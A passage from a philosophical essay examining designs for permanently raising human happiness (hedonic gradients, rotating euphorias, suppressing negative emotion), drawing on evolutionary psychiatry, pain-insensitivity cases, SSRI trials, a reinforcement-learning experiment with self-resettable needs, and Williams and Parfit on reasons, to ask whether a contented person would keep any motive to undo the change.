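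The theory works for any finite limits, so the bottom of the scale could be +70, and feeling "as bad as she can" could still mean feeling good. For a given threshold, though, the distance from bottom to top matters. If one route meets the target 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the first is better by a tenth of that distance, which is 2 points on today's scale and 3 on Pearce's. On the squeezed scale the difference is only 0.2, so the forager might as well choose at random.

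Gradients therefore work if the ceiling can rise along with the floor. Rayo and Becker assume that a brain capable of more extreme rewards would need extra resources. Pearce expects engineers to raise the ceiling, and writes that tomorrow's floor could lie above today's ceiling. But he says that modifying the dozen or so genes he lists on HedWeb could "defang and even trivialise unpleasant experience", which would raise the floor. If engineers could do no more than that, they would narrow the range between the worst and best feelings.

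Rayo and Becker also consider a version of their theory that is less favourable to Pearce, in which the body works best at a neutral level of happiness and any departure from that level strains it. The position of the scale then matters as well as its width, because someone living permanently at +85 would strain their body all the time. Nobody knows whether human bodies work this way. The theory describes what natural selection would have favoured among foragers, and neither version shows how small a difference people can feel.

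### Why people get used to things

A step is useful only if the target is set at the right level. If fruit becomes plentiful and the forager's target stays the same, every route will beat it and feel equally wonderful, so her feelings won't help her choose. Her target therefore has to move. In the simplest case that Rayo and Becker work out, it becomes whatever she brought home last time. If a good or bad season affects everyone, the target also depends on her neighbours' harvest, because comparing herself with them separates the quality of her choices from the luck of the season. On this theory, people get used to good things and envy their neighbours because both habits keep their feelings a reliable guide to which choices are better. The drawback is that the forager is no happier on average in years of plenty than in lean ones.

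In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested a related idea by simulating learning agents whose reward depended on their expectations and on comparisons, as well as on the task itself. These agents were less happy, by the simulation's measure, but learned faster.

The agents had a standard they could fall short of, and a drop from 90 to 80 falls short of a standard as surely as a drop from 5 to −5. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that learning requires discontent.

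According to *Reward Centering* (2024), standard methods learn much worse when researchers add a constant to every reward in a continuing problem, even though the best policy stays the same. This could happen if a learner assumes that anything it hasn't tried is worth zero. If its job feels like −6, it looks for something else. With 20 added, the same job feels like 14, which is better than zero, so the learner stays, not knowing that every other job has also improved by 20.

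*Reward Centering* proposes subtracting the average of past rewards from each new one, so that a constant added to every reward no longer affects learning. Habituation does something similar. An engineer could perhaps let Joan's brain learn from the corrected signal, in which a poor week still registers as −3, and separately make all her weeks feel 20 points better. Pearce's plan to keep the hedonic treadmill but raise its level would have to work roughly this way.

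It is uncertain whether Joan would keep feeling the extra 20. In Blain and Rutledge's *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), people played a game in which the size of a reward had nothing to do with its probability. The players' happiness from moment to moment depended on how far off their estimates of the probability had been, which was what they needed to learn, and not on whether the reward was larger or smaller than they had expected. A constant bonus would not be surprising, so if all happiness worked like this, Joan would stop noticing her implant, and gradients would leave her motivated but no happier than she was before the operation. However, Blain and Rutledge measured passing moods during a game, and some people are more cheerful than others for years, so surprise cannot fully explain happiness.

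All these models also use a single number for what an agent feels and what motivates it. In the brain, liking and wanting can occur without each other. In his 2026 revision of an essay on HedWeb, Pearce concedes that a genetic change could raise liking while eliminating wanting, producing a creature that felt good but had no motivation to engage with the world. He says engineers must preserve the system behind wanting. Variation in how good things feel is therefore not enough to keep people motivated, and it may not be necessary either. The cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose too weak to feel wanted it without getting any pleasure from it, and a person in constant bliss whose wanting still rose and fell with events might well go to work.

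### What going back would cost

Joan would lose her yearly bonus of 20 if she died or switched the implant off. In the enjoyable job, her wellbeing is 25 a year with the implant on and would be 5 with it off. Over ten years, that adds up to 250 or 50, so she would lose 200 by switching it off. On the old scale, that is the full gap between a life spent at −10 and one spent at +10, and no ordinary choice makes as large a difference. Even if she tried her old mood for only a year, she would lose 20, while changing jobs gains her only 3 a year.

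A person can be highly motivated within the design and have no motive to revise it. With gradients of wellbeing, Joan may be ambitious and curious. She will leave a bad job, apologise after a quarrel and get the roof mended, because each of these makes her feel better. But they give her no reason to switch the implant off, because it adds the same 20 to every feeling, and she can't learn anything about that addition by moving from one feeling to another. Someone who watched her choose between safe jobs could not tell whether the implant was on, though her new caution about dangerous ones might reveal it.

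Joan would still respond better with gradients than she did when she put the manufacturer's letter in the drawer. If she expected deafness to lower her wellbeing by 4 points a year, or 40 in total, she would book an appointment and buy a hearing aid. She would not switch the implant off, because she would avoid losing those 40 points but lose 200 others. If she came to feel uneasy about the implant itself, the unease would have to lower her mood by more than 20 points, all year round, before turning it off looked like an improvement.

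Whether unease could run that deep depends on how far the design lifts people. If the worst day after the change feels better than the best day before it, as +70 is better than +10, no dip is deep enough. With a gentler design, such as the mild version of gradients in which feelings run from 4 to 10, the ranges before and after the change overlap. Suppose a composer finds after the change that she can no longer write music, and her days settle at 5. If she expects to write again without the implant, and remembers those days as a 7, her feelings alone give her a motive to go back. A modest uplift is therefore easier to regret than a large one, which is an advantage of the modest one.

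By the same sums, Joan does have a motive to revise the design upwards. Turning the implant up by another 10 is worth 100 to her, more than three times what she gained by changing jobs. Pearce expects people to choose ever higher settings as they gain control over pleasure and pain, and he asks who would rather be a hedonic billionaire than a hedonic trillionaire. The patient in Tübingen was at only 3 volts when he asked for more. Pearce also looks forward to genetic safeguards that would make unpleasant states impossible "and ultimately inconceivable".

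Joan would go back to life without the implant only for a reason that does not depend on how she expects to feel. Before the operation, she may have promised her sister that she would turn it off for one month every ten years. Or she may want to know whether she would still choose the same friends without it. Calculations that score every option by anticipated feeling leave out such reasons, but people act on them, sometimes making great sacrifices to do so.

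If Pearce is right that a higher set point leaves people's values alone, Joan's promise would still matter to her after the operation, which would help her keep it. It would have to matter a lot, because many people keep promises partly because they feel terrible when they break them, and on this design a broken promise might only take Joan from 25 to 22 for a week or two.

### Moving from one euphoria to the next

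Gómez-Emilsson proposes a different way to keep people motivated, which starts from the problems with euphoria today. The more often people use a drug or seek a thrill, the less effect it has. Coming down also brings on the opposite state, so too much calm leads to constant low-level anxiety and too much excitement leads to low-level depression.

He doubts it would be wise to remove these effects and let people stay in one euphoria. An energetic euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. He points to people on methamphetamine who spend tens of hours on the same repetitive task. He also thinks it narrows people's sense of themselves to the present moment, so they stop planning for old age.

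In his daily cycle, each euphoria still fades with use, but the next euphoria follows it instead of misery. His imaginary couple, Link and Leona, work intensely in the morning, become creative in the afternoon and relax deeply at night.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fresh euphoria feels like 9 and loses a point every two hours. After six hours, Link's morning mood is down to 6 and the afternoon one would start at 9, so he moves on. The drop of 3 motivates him without any pain. But he moves because he has spent six hours in one mood, not because of anything that happened in the world. Rotation alone would not alert him to a leaking roof. Gómez-Emilsson addresses this separately by requiring that a redesigned mind keep a reasonably accurate picture of its surroundings.

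Nobody has built anything of the kind, and he expects that a genetic version would take billions of dollars of research. He does have data on how moods follow one another, from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network called the Experience Project, who described their mood by choosing from 176 words. People who reported feeling "hopeful" or "relieved" were often moving from a depressed cluster of moods to a happier one. People who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in the happy moods for unusually long. The data suggest that people move between moods in regular patterns, but they don't suggest that new patterns could be engineered.

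Gómez-Emilsson's list of traits includes the power to leave any state that holds a person in place, but someone with that power may still be unable to leave the design. In a network of states like the one he mapped, a person can move freely among a group of states and have no route out of it. Mathematicians call such a group closed. Link could change his mood three times a day for fifty years and never return to his old one. Fading wouldn't drive him out either, because each euphoria loses its appeal only in comparison with the next. Even at its stalest, his morning mood is a 6, while Joan's mood on a dull Tuesday was a 1. Fading would return him to his old mood only if the whole cycle went stale or that mood were part of the cycle, and Gómez-Emilsson proposes neither.

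Rotation might improve people's ability to reconsider more than their motive to do so. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that relaxation lets people see their lives in decades, so in the evening Link could review the ideas that had excited him that morning and drop the foolish ones. The woman in New York who spent whole days using her stimulator had no such change of mood. Link might judge his job, his friends or where to live differently in different moods. But he would feel wonderful in all of them, so comparing them would not show him how the redesign itself had affected his judgement.

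## What is lost when negative emotion is suppressed?

Joan could have asked for a more modest operation that removed only her bad feelings. Of the three designs, this is the closest to what doctors can already do. In *What Good Is Feeling Bad?*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (1991) describes a woman who came to him for a refill of fluoxetine (Prozac). She had started taking it to lose weight, and he found no sign that she had ever suffered from depression. On the drug she could talk to anyone at a party, made decisions more easily, and hardly ever felt bad.

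Nesse was unsure what to do. His patient had no complaints and only minor side effects from the drug, but he suspected that bad feelings might be useful. He gave her a few more pills and asked her to come back to talk about her life in more detail. If the drug had stopped her noticing that something was wrong, she could not have told him so at the first appointment.

### What bad feelings do

Nesse reasons that bad feelings evolved because they helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. He compares them to a car's oil light. A driver who dislikes the light and cuts its wire will feel better at first, but will have no warning before the engine fails.

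Nesse argues that a warning of injury has to be unpleasant because stopping the injury must take priority over whatever else a person is doing. He thinks that if she merely noticed her hand was burning, as she might notice that it was raining, she would not stop to deal with it. His brother once got a fish hook stuck in his ear just as the fish had started biting. The pain made him stop fishing and pull it out, and the memory of it has made him wear a hat for fishing ever since.

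Fear protects people from harm that has not happened yet, and much of that harm is social. Nesse imagines a relentlessly self-confident early human who challenges the leader, is thrown out of the group and almost certainly dies on the savanna.

Low mood is harder to explain, because it makes people do less. Nesse favors the hypothesis that mood controls how people invest their time and energy. Most people are a little too optimistic, which helps them stick with a good marriage or career through a bad patch. After repeated failure, the optimism fades and they judge their prospects more harshly. A farmer whose field has washed out three years in a row should probably stop planting it. *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* (Nesse and Ellsworth, 2009) describes an earlier stage, in which frustration leads a person to test how big an obstacle is and look for ways around it. Low mood follows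 if there are none. Nesse predicts that people with no capacity for low mood would waste a lot of effort on hopeless projects, and he wanted researchers to find such people and test this.

Boredom serves a similar purpose on a smaller scale. According to *On the Function of Boredom*, it sets in when a person's feelings about an activity start to fade, and it prompts her to look for something else to do, even something that may feel worse. Anger concerns relations with other people. In *Emotions*, Nesse gives the example of two people who have traded favours for years until one of them cheats.

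A feeling can serve a person's genes without doing the person any good. Nesse and Ellsworth say that jealousy tends to increase the number of children people have, even when it harms their interests. A person who stopped feeling jealous might therefore be no worse off.

Losing every bad feeling at once is riskier, as the invented scale of hedonic tone shows. Suppose a friend asks Joan to invest her savings in a restaurant that is as likely to fail as to succeed. Success would feel as good as her birthday, and failure as bad as her brother's death. If she said no, she would feel neither good nor bad.

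| Design | Success | Failure | Average if she invests | If she says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | −9 | −2 | 0 |
| Constant bliss | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradients | 8.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 7 |
| Suppression | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Before the change, she declines to invest because the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. She also declines under gradients, which shrink gains and losses in the same proportion. Under suppression, she invests because she can still look forward to success but has nothing to dread. Under constant bliss, she has no preference.

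Joan may also know perfectly well what bankruptcy means and refuse for that reason. To learn how far people can rely on such knowledge alone, we need evidence from people who lack the relevant feelings.

### When it is safe to ignore an alarm

Nesse does not think people should put up with all their bad feelings. Doctors suppress pain, fever and nausea every day with little harm. In 1991 he noted that ten million Americans a year were taking medication for anxiety and that no epidemic of risky behaviour had followed.

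Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why with an example. Someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories and guarantees safety, while a lion attack costs the equivalent of 10,000. If *p* is the probability that the noise is a lion, staying put costs 10,000 × *p* on average. Running is therefore the better choice whenever

*p > 100 / 10,000 = 1 per cent*

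A person with well-adjusted fear will run from a noise that has only a 2 per cent chance of being a lion, and 98 times out of 100 there will be no lion. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of alarms will be false, but strictly that figure applies only to the faintest noises worth running from, since a loud roar is much more likely to be a lion.

Suppose a drug removes a person's fear of the faintest noises that might be a lion. Over 1,000 such noises, she saves 100,000 calories by not running but loses 100,000 to the ten lions she meets, so she breaks even. If lions were ten times rarer, she would meet only one and come out 90,000 calories ahead. People today meet few lions, so they can probably do without much of the fear they inherited.

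But if the drug also removes her fear of a roar that has a 50 per cent chance of coming from a lion, then each time she doesn't run, she saves 100 calories but loses 5,000 on average. Nesse compares this to taking too much cough medicine after surgery, which can lead to pneumonia.

The smoke detector principle is therefore a good argument for making people less fearful, but it supports full suppression only if people can recognise serious problems in some other way. Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety. Modern people have smoke detectors, blood tests and weather forecasts, but Joan could not use any of these to find out that she is in the wrong job.

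### Living without pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. Mutations in the gene SCN9A had disabled a channel that their nerves needed to send pain signals. The children could still feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when they were small, and some had fractures that nobody noticed until the child limped. The researchers had first heard of the condition through a boy, a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him.

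These children support Nesse's answer to why pain has to hurt, because they could feel pressure on their tongues but kept biting. Nesse remembers a boy at his school who could not feel pain, and whose mother had to check his whole body for injuries every night. He wrote in 1991 that people who cannot feel pain usually die in early adulthood. Adults with SCN9A mutations have since taken part in research, so the outlook may be less bleak for some.

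Jo Cameron, whom Pearce cites as evidence for a happier species, has done far better. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. She came to the researchers' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had burned and cut herself many times without pain, and often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed the injury. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Habib and colleagues describe her as happy, talkative and active, and she told them she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

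Two genetic changes seem to be responsible. She has a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. She is also missing a stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch out of human cells in a dish reduced the FAAH gene's activity by about half. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he feels somewhat less pain than most people.

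Cameron has done better than the children in Pakistan, possibly for several reasons. Tests showed she was less sensitive to heat than normal, so she may still get some warning. Her wounds heal quickly. She can smell a burn, whereas a later study found that people with SCN9A mutations have no sense of smell. She may also have been lucky, since someone with the same genes who died in a fire at 20 would not be in the literature.

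Her good fortune has had drawbacks. Her hip degenerated badly without hurting, and she had it replaced at 65. Her right thumb was deformed and losing its function by the time she had surgery on her hand. She appears to have sought help when her joints stopped working, whereas months or years of pain would have sent other people sooner. She also forgets words in mid-sentence and loses her keys. Habib and colleagues note that raised anandamide causes short-term memory problems in mice, so her poor memory and her calm may share a cause. If so, a drug that copied the effect of her genes might slightly weaken the memory people need to compare their lives before and after taking it.

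No such drug exists. Companies have developed many drugs that block FAAH, but none has succeeded in trials. One caused a fatal brain reaction, which researchers later traced to its effects on other targets.

Cameron's case is good evidence that a person can live well with very little pain or anxiety, but weaker evidence that she could tell if her temperament were causing her problems. Unlike a stiff hip, a tendency to trust the wrong people might never become obvious to her, and the questionnaires measure only worry and low mood.

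### Blunted moods

Antidepressants reduce negative emotion for many people, but patients often report emotional blunting, in which sadness, joy and concern for others all become fainter. *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments* (Goodwin et al., 2017) surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and 46 per cent reported some blunting. Roughly as many welcomed it as disliked it. The survey cannot show how much of the blunting the drugs caused, because depression itself dulls feeling, and the patients with the most remaining depression also reported the most blunting.

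Trials on healthy people avoid this problem. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers either escitalopram, a common SSRI, or a placebo, without telling them which. According to the review *SSRIs*, 32 took the drug for more than 21 days and 34 took the placebo. Those on the drug were less sensitive to reinforcement in two learning tasks.

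Reinforcement sensitivity is a measure of how strongly a person's choices depend on what she has learned about their rewards. A standard formula gives the probability that she will choose option A over option B:

*P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))*

*V_A* and *V_B* are the rewards she has learned to expect from the two options, and *β* is her sensitivity to the difference between them. Suppose she expects 0.8 from A and 0.2 from B. If *β* is 5, she chooses A about 95 per cent of the time. If *β* falls to 2.5, she chooses A about 82 per cent of the time, although her expectations have not changed. Halving *β* has the same effect as halving the difference between the rewards, so the drug may have some of the same effect as narrowing the range of feeling.

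One of the tasks involved reversal learning, in which people learn which of two options is rewarded more often and the experimenters then swap them. This tests reconsideration on a small scale, because the choice that used to be right is now wrong and people can learn this only from disappointing results. A person with lower sensitivity can still discover the swap but acts on it less consistently.

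*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports a more specific effect. Among 64 healthy volunteers, those on escitalopram learned less from punishment than those on placebo. The dose, duration and group sizes closely match those in the Langley trial, so the two studies may share participants. If they do, they are not independent evidence.

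Both experiments lasted a few weeks and involved simple tasks in a laboratory. Neither shows that people on antidepressants stay longer in bad jobs or bad marriages. The drugs may well give someone with severe depression enough energy to leave instead. Nesse himself thinks that doctors can safely block much of the suffering of people with chronic depression. He is concerned about people like his patient, whose mood was working normally.

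### Ambition

In *The End of Suffering*, Power quotes the psychiatrist Bruce Charlton, who suspects that a society of perfectly happy people would lose out to one whose members sacrifice happiness for wealth or status. Pearce replies that euphoria tends to make people assertive and motivated, while low mood goes with submission. Charlton accepts that happy people are often driven, but still expects that a society that deliberately kept its citizens very driven and a little less happy would win.

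Oishi, Diener and Lucas (2007), in *The Optimum Level of Well-Being*, used large international surveys and studies that followed the same people for years to examine whether the happiest people achieve the most. The happiest people had the most successful close relationships and did the most voluntary work, but people who were slightly less happy did best in income, education and political participation.

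The highest earners would typically rate their happiness at 8 or 9 out of 10, so these results don't support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that ambition requires discontent. Some people who answer 10 may simply prefer the top of any scale. If they also tend to be less educated, this would produce part of the pattern even if happiness had no effect. The longer studies help establish whether happiness came first, but they can't show that it caused the differences, because participants weren't randomly assigned a level of happiness.

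The finding fits Nesse's account of mood as a guide to investment. Someone already completely satisfied with her income has less reason to study for another qualification and might rather see her friends. That may be a sensible way to live. Whether it is a loss depends on what she wanted before she became so satisfied and whether she still cares about it.

Political participation is different because other people depend on it. Joan can decide for herself that she has enough money, but if she stops going to meetings about the safety of mood implants, other patients will have one fewer person looking out for them.

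### Protest

*Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification on Support for Redistributive Social Policies* (Wakslak et al., 2007) links the belief that existing social arrangements are fair to less moral outrage and less support for helping the disadvantaged. In one study, people who held this belief more strongly showed less of both. In another, participants who read stories about people rising from poverty to wealth felt less outrage and were less willing to help. In both studies, outrage accounted for the difference in willingness to help, while guilt and general distress did not.

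The stories changed participants' beliefs as well as their feelings. A person who has just read about a self-made millionaire may decide that the poor need less help, and her outrage would then fade because her opinion had changed. So it is hard to tell from this work what would happen if a drug removed the outrage without changing her opinions.

In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford and colleagues (2019) studied people who had voted for Hillary Clinton, after she lost. Some of these voters calmed themselves by reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting event in a way that makes it less upsetting. Those who succeeded felt better, but they also intended to take less political action. In a further experiment, the researchers had some participants practise reappraisal. This reduced their negative emotion, which in turn reduced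 their intentions to act.

The voters had not changed sides and presumably still thought that the wrong candidate had won, so they had as much reason to act as before but less motivation. The same was true of Joan when she put the manufacturer's letter in the drawer.

The effects are too small to show that calm people never protest, and most of the evidence concerns one country after one election. Angry people also protest against the wrong things, and exhaustion makes activists quit. A movement might do better over ten years if its members can sometimes calm themselves down. Reappraisal allows this because it wears off and people choose when to use it, whereas Joan's implant would calm her about everything, including news about the implant.

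### Software that can reset its own needs

It would be unethical to give people a button that cancels all their needs and watch them for years, but Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, ran a similar experiment on reinforcement learning agents. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less if it took longer.

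The agent also had three "needs", each a number that began at 0.5. They fell when the agent saw a new view, picked something up or opened a door, and rose slowly the rest of the time. Metoyer squared the three numbers and added them up to get the agent's drive, which therefore began at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent gained points when the drive fell and lost them when it rose. These gains and losses add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

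In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. An agent that used it but never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated that an agent that used it once or twice and then went to the goal would earn at least 1.46 on every layout checked. The best strategy was to use the reset and also do the task.

The agents did not learn this strategy. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

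The agents behaved almost at random, which doesn't fit a picture of contented agents giving up on the world. Metoyer measured how evenly they spread their choices over the seven available actions, on a scale where completely random choice scores 1.95. Agents with the reset action typically scored between 1.84 and 1.94. Most of these agents had stumbled on the goal early in training, but of the 77 that found it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned to reach it. So they had mostly failed to learn the task, rather than learned it and then lost interest.

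Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and earns it nearly all the available relief. It then has little left to learn from, and the rare reward for reaching the goal is hard to pick out among the frequent small ones. If anything like this happens in people, it would matter more for a child born with the design than for Joan, who learned how to live before her operation.

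We can learn more about suppression by comparing versions of the agent. In one setting, agents with no needs solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs they could satisfy only by acting on the world solved it in all 20, and agents with needs they could reset solved it in 1. The needs helped as long as the agent could not turn them off without penalty.

In the same setting, Metoyer also charged the agents for each reset:

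| Cost of a reset | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore the task in every run. Metoyer had predicted it would not be, and reports this with the other failed predictions. The work covers two simple tasks and one learning method, and nobody knows whether a different method would fail in the same way.

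### Could a milder signal do the same work?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Power that if people could no longer feel the pain of a hot stove, they would need "some other system" to make them pull their hands away. He thought psychological suffering would be much harder to replace. Pearce proposes that a dip from one good feeling to a less good one could serve as the other system.

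Metoyer's agents give this reply some support. They presumably felt nothing, yet three numerical signals helped them learn to solve the task more reliably. A dissatisfaction signal can work without hurting, provided that it changes what the agent does and the agent cannot easily silence it.

The surgeon Paul Brand discovered how hard that second condition is to meet in people. He treated patients with leprosy, which destroys the nerves that carry pain, and he describes in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, how his team tried to build a substitute. They put pressure sensors in gloves and shoes and connected them to a sound or a light. Patients ignored both when they were busy. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling. These worked, but patients would switch the system off before doing something that would trigger a shock,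 and switch it on again afterwards. Brand eventually gave up on the project.

His patients could not have been expected to care about a beep as much as about pain, so the failure does not show that all milder signals would fail. Pearce's dips would be changes in how a person feels, and losing 18 points of happiness could well be more persuasive than a light on a glove. No one has tested this, and Jo Cameron's case is not evidence either way because she seems to get little or no dip when she burns herself. The project does show that a warning fails if people can turn it off when they least want to hear it, which is when they most need it.

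The dangers discussed so far arise within a life. To reverse the design, Joan would need a signal that something was wrong with the design itself, and some emotions are much better than others at providing one. Pain and fear mostly warn about particular threats, such as stoves and lions. If she lost both, smoke alarms, regular scans and a sister who checks on her could replace much of their function. The loss would also show up quickly, in burns and accidents.

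Low mood has more to do with whether a whole way of living is working. If Nesse is right, it makes people reassess their goals after repeated failure, and they could in principle also reassess the decision to have the implant. Anger matters when somebody else is responsible, for example if the manufacturer had known that the device damaged hearing before selling it to Joan. Other people can be angry on her behalf unless they have all had the same operation.

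Boredom may be the most important of these emotions, although designers would be least likely to worry about removing it. According to *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise*, people who get bored during a pleasant experience appear to switch to unpleasant ones. Most bad feelings push people towards something that feels better, but boredom can push them out of something that already feels good. Joan would need that push to pick up the switch.

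That evidence comes from people bored with an activity, and it may not be possible to be bored with one's own good mood. If Joan did grow restless, she might take up sailing and never think of the implant. Boredom would also count as a negative emotion, so the suppression design would remove it unless someone made an exception.

A substitute for low mood or boredom would be harder to build than one for pain. Engineers can make a sensor for burns because they agree on what temperature damages skin. A sensor for a life that is going badly would need a similar threshold, and somebody would have to decide where to set it.

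## Would a contented agent have a reason to go back?

Suppose nobody ever builds a sensor for a life that is going badly, and Joan carries on as she is. She is happy, she knows what the implant does, and she doesn't want anything to change. Perhaps she needs no warning, because nothing is wrong. A defender of the design could put this as an argument:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if one of her own motives would support it after she had thought the matter through soundly.
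2. The redesign leaves Joan with no motive that would support going back, however well she thinks.
3. So Joan has no reason to go back.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. If the conclusion is true, a sister who urges Joan to switch the implant off isn't pointing out a reason Joan has overlooked, because Joan has no such reason.

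### Does a reason have to be able to move her?

The first premise comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who defends a version of it in *Internal and external reasons*. An internal reason depends on something that can motivate the person, while an external reason would hold regardless of what can motivate them. Williams suspects that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of making some other point.

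Under his theory, people don't always have a reason to do what they feel like doing. If a man wants a gin and tonic but the bottle in front of him contains petrol, he has no reason to drink from it, because his desire to do so depends on a false belief. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If Joan cared about her hearing, she had a reason to see a doctor before the manufacturer's letter arrived. And thinking can change what a person wants. Someone who imagines an outcome in more detail may lose her desire for it or acquire a new one.

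Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family wants him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might insist that he has a reason to enlist anyway, and Williams asks how Owen could come to believe this by reasoning correctly. He would have to start from something he already cares about. If sound reasoning led him from that to enlisting, his reason to enlist was internal all along. If it didn't, a stirring speech might still persuade him, but that would not show that his family was right. They may call him selfish, or say that things would go better if he enlisted, but Williams thinks they are bluffing if they also call him irrational.

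Joan's family are in much the same position. If nothing she cares about leads to the switch, they can call her indifference sad or unfair to them, but they cannot accuse her of a mistake in reasoning.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, thought Williams was wrong. In *On What Matters* (2011) he imagines a man who knows that some future event will put him in agony. Even after thinking about it as carefully as anyone could, the man has no wish to avoid the agony, and it would not get in the way of anything else he wants. By Williams's test he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit finds this absurd and concludes that the nature of agony gives the man a reason to avoid it, whether or not he cares.

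Defenders of Williams can reply that such a man is nearly impossible to imagine, and that we therefore assume he has ordinary motives without noticing. Williams makes a similar point about a patient who persistently denies any interest in his own health. When we say that the patient has a reason to take his medicine, we may be thinking that "really at some level he must want to be well".

The American philosopher Sharon Street accepts the strange result instead. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* takes its title from an older case of Parfit's, about a man who cares about pain normally, except when it falls on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Street argues that if we imagine such a person in full, with values that fit together, he will seem alien to us but need not be making a mistake. *Against a Defense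 of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which disputes her view, reports one complication she raises. If the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer.

Parfit's cases are persuasive largely because the man will be in agony on Tuesday, however calm he is about it on Monday. If Joan's implant keeps working, she will never be in agony or even mind her condition. So Parfit could be right about agony without Joan having any reason to go back. His view might even give her a reason not to. If switching off the implant would bring her years of misery and she somehow didn't care, he would say she had a reason to leave it on. Rejecting the first premise allows for a reason that doesn't move her, but we would still need to say what that reason is.

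Philosophers who accept some version of the first premise also disagree about what counts as thinking soundly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several proposals, including full information, a vivid awareness of the relevant facts, and ideal virtue. Michael Smith expects that fully informed people who had resolved the conflicts among their desires would all want the same things. In that case the implant could not change Joan's reasons, because a fully informed Joan would want what everyone else would. Richard Joyce replies that what people would end up wanting depends on what they wanted at the start. If he is right, a surgeon who changes what Joan cares about can also take away some of her reasons. Nobody can check, because no one has ever been fully informed. But well-informed people who have argued for years still want very different things, which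 is some evidence for Joyce.

### What survives the operation

The second premise is easier to attack. Williams says that *S* can contain "dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and various projects". An implant that lifts Joan's mood will affect her patterns of emotional reaction, but it need not affect her loyalties or projects.

Suppose Joan remembers that she used to spend whole evenings writing letters of sympathy, and notices that she now finishes them in five minutes. She can think that her friends deserved the longer letters without feeling bad about it. She may also care about the truth, and realise that she has only ever judged the implant while it was running. Or she may hear that a younger cousin is considering the same operation, and want to advise her honestly. Each of these thoughts, like the promise she made to her sister, gives her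 a motive to turn the device off.

Most of these are reasons to return to her old mood only briefly. A month would be enough to keep her promise, test her judgement and advise her cousin. Only the letters give her a reason to go back for good, and she could resolve to write longer ones instead.

Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017), which holds that contentment is as good as experience can get, lends support to this reply. It distinguishes cravings from reflection-based desires. A craving is a felt need to change something about one's present experience, such as thirst on a hot day. A reflection-based desire is a wish for something because it serves one's goals, such as a wish for a university degree.

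Gloor imagines lying half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning and learning that the most intense pleasure of your life is available a minute's walk away through the cold. You would remember nothing the next day. Gloor thinks you would make no mistake by staying in bed. But if one of your goals is to experience a lot of pleasure over your lifetime, you might get up for that reason alone, even though you were comfortable where you were. Joan could likewise give up a comfortable mood for the sake of a goal.

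The second premise is more plausible if the operation also damaged Joan's imagination. Williams thinks imagination is part of deliberation, and he says there are no fixed boundaries on "the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". Suppose Joan can no longer picture her old life, but a week with the switch off would make her want it back. If that week would count as thinking the matter through, she has a reason to go back that she cannot discover while the switch is on. If it would only give her new wants, as a stirring speech might give Owen, she has no such reason. Williams deliberately leaves the boundary between deliberating and acquiring new wants vague, and he regards this as a virtue of his theory. For most purposes it probably is, but it leaves Joan's case undecided.

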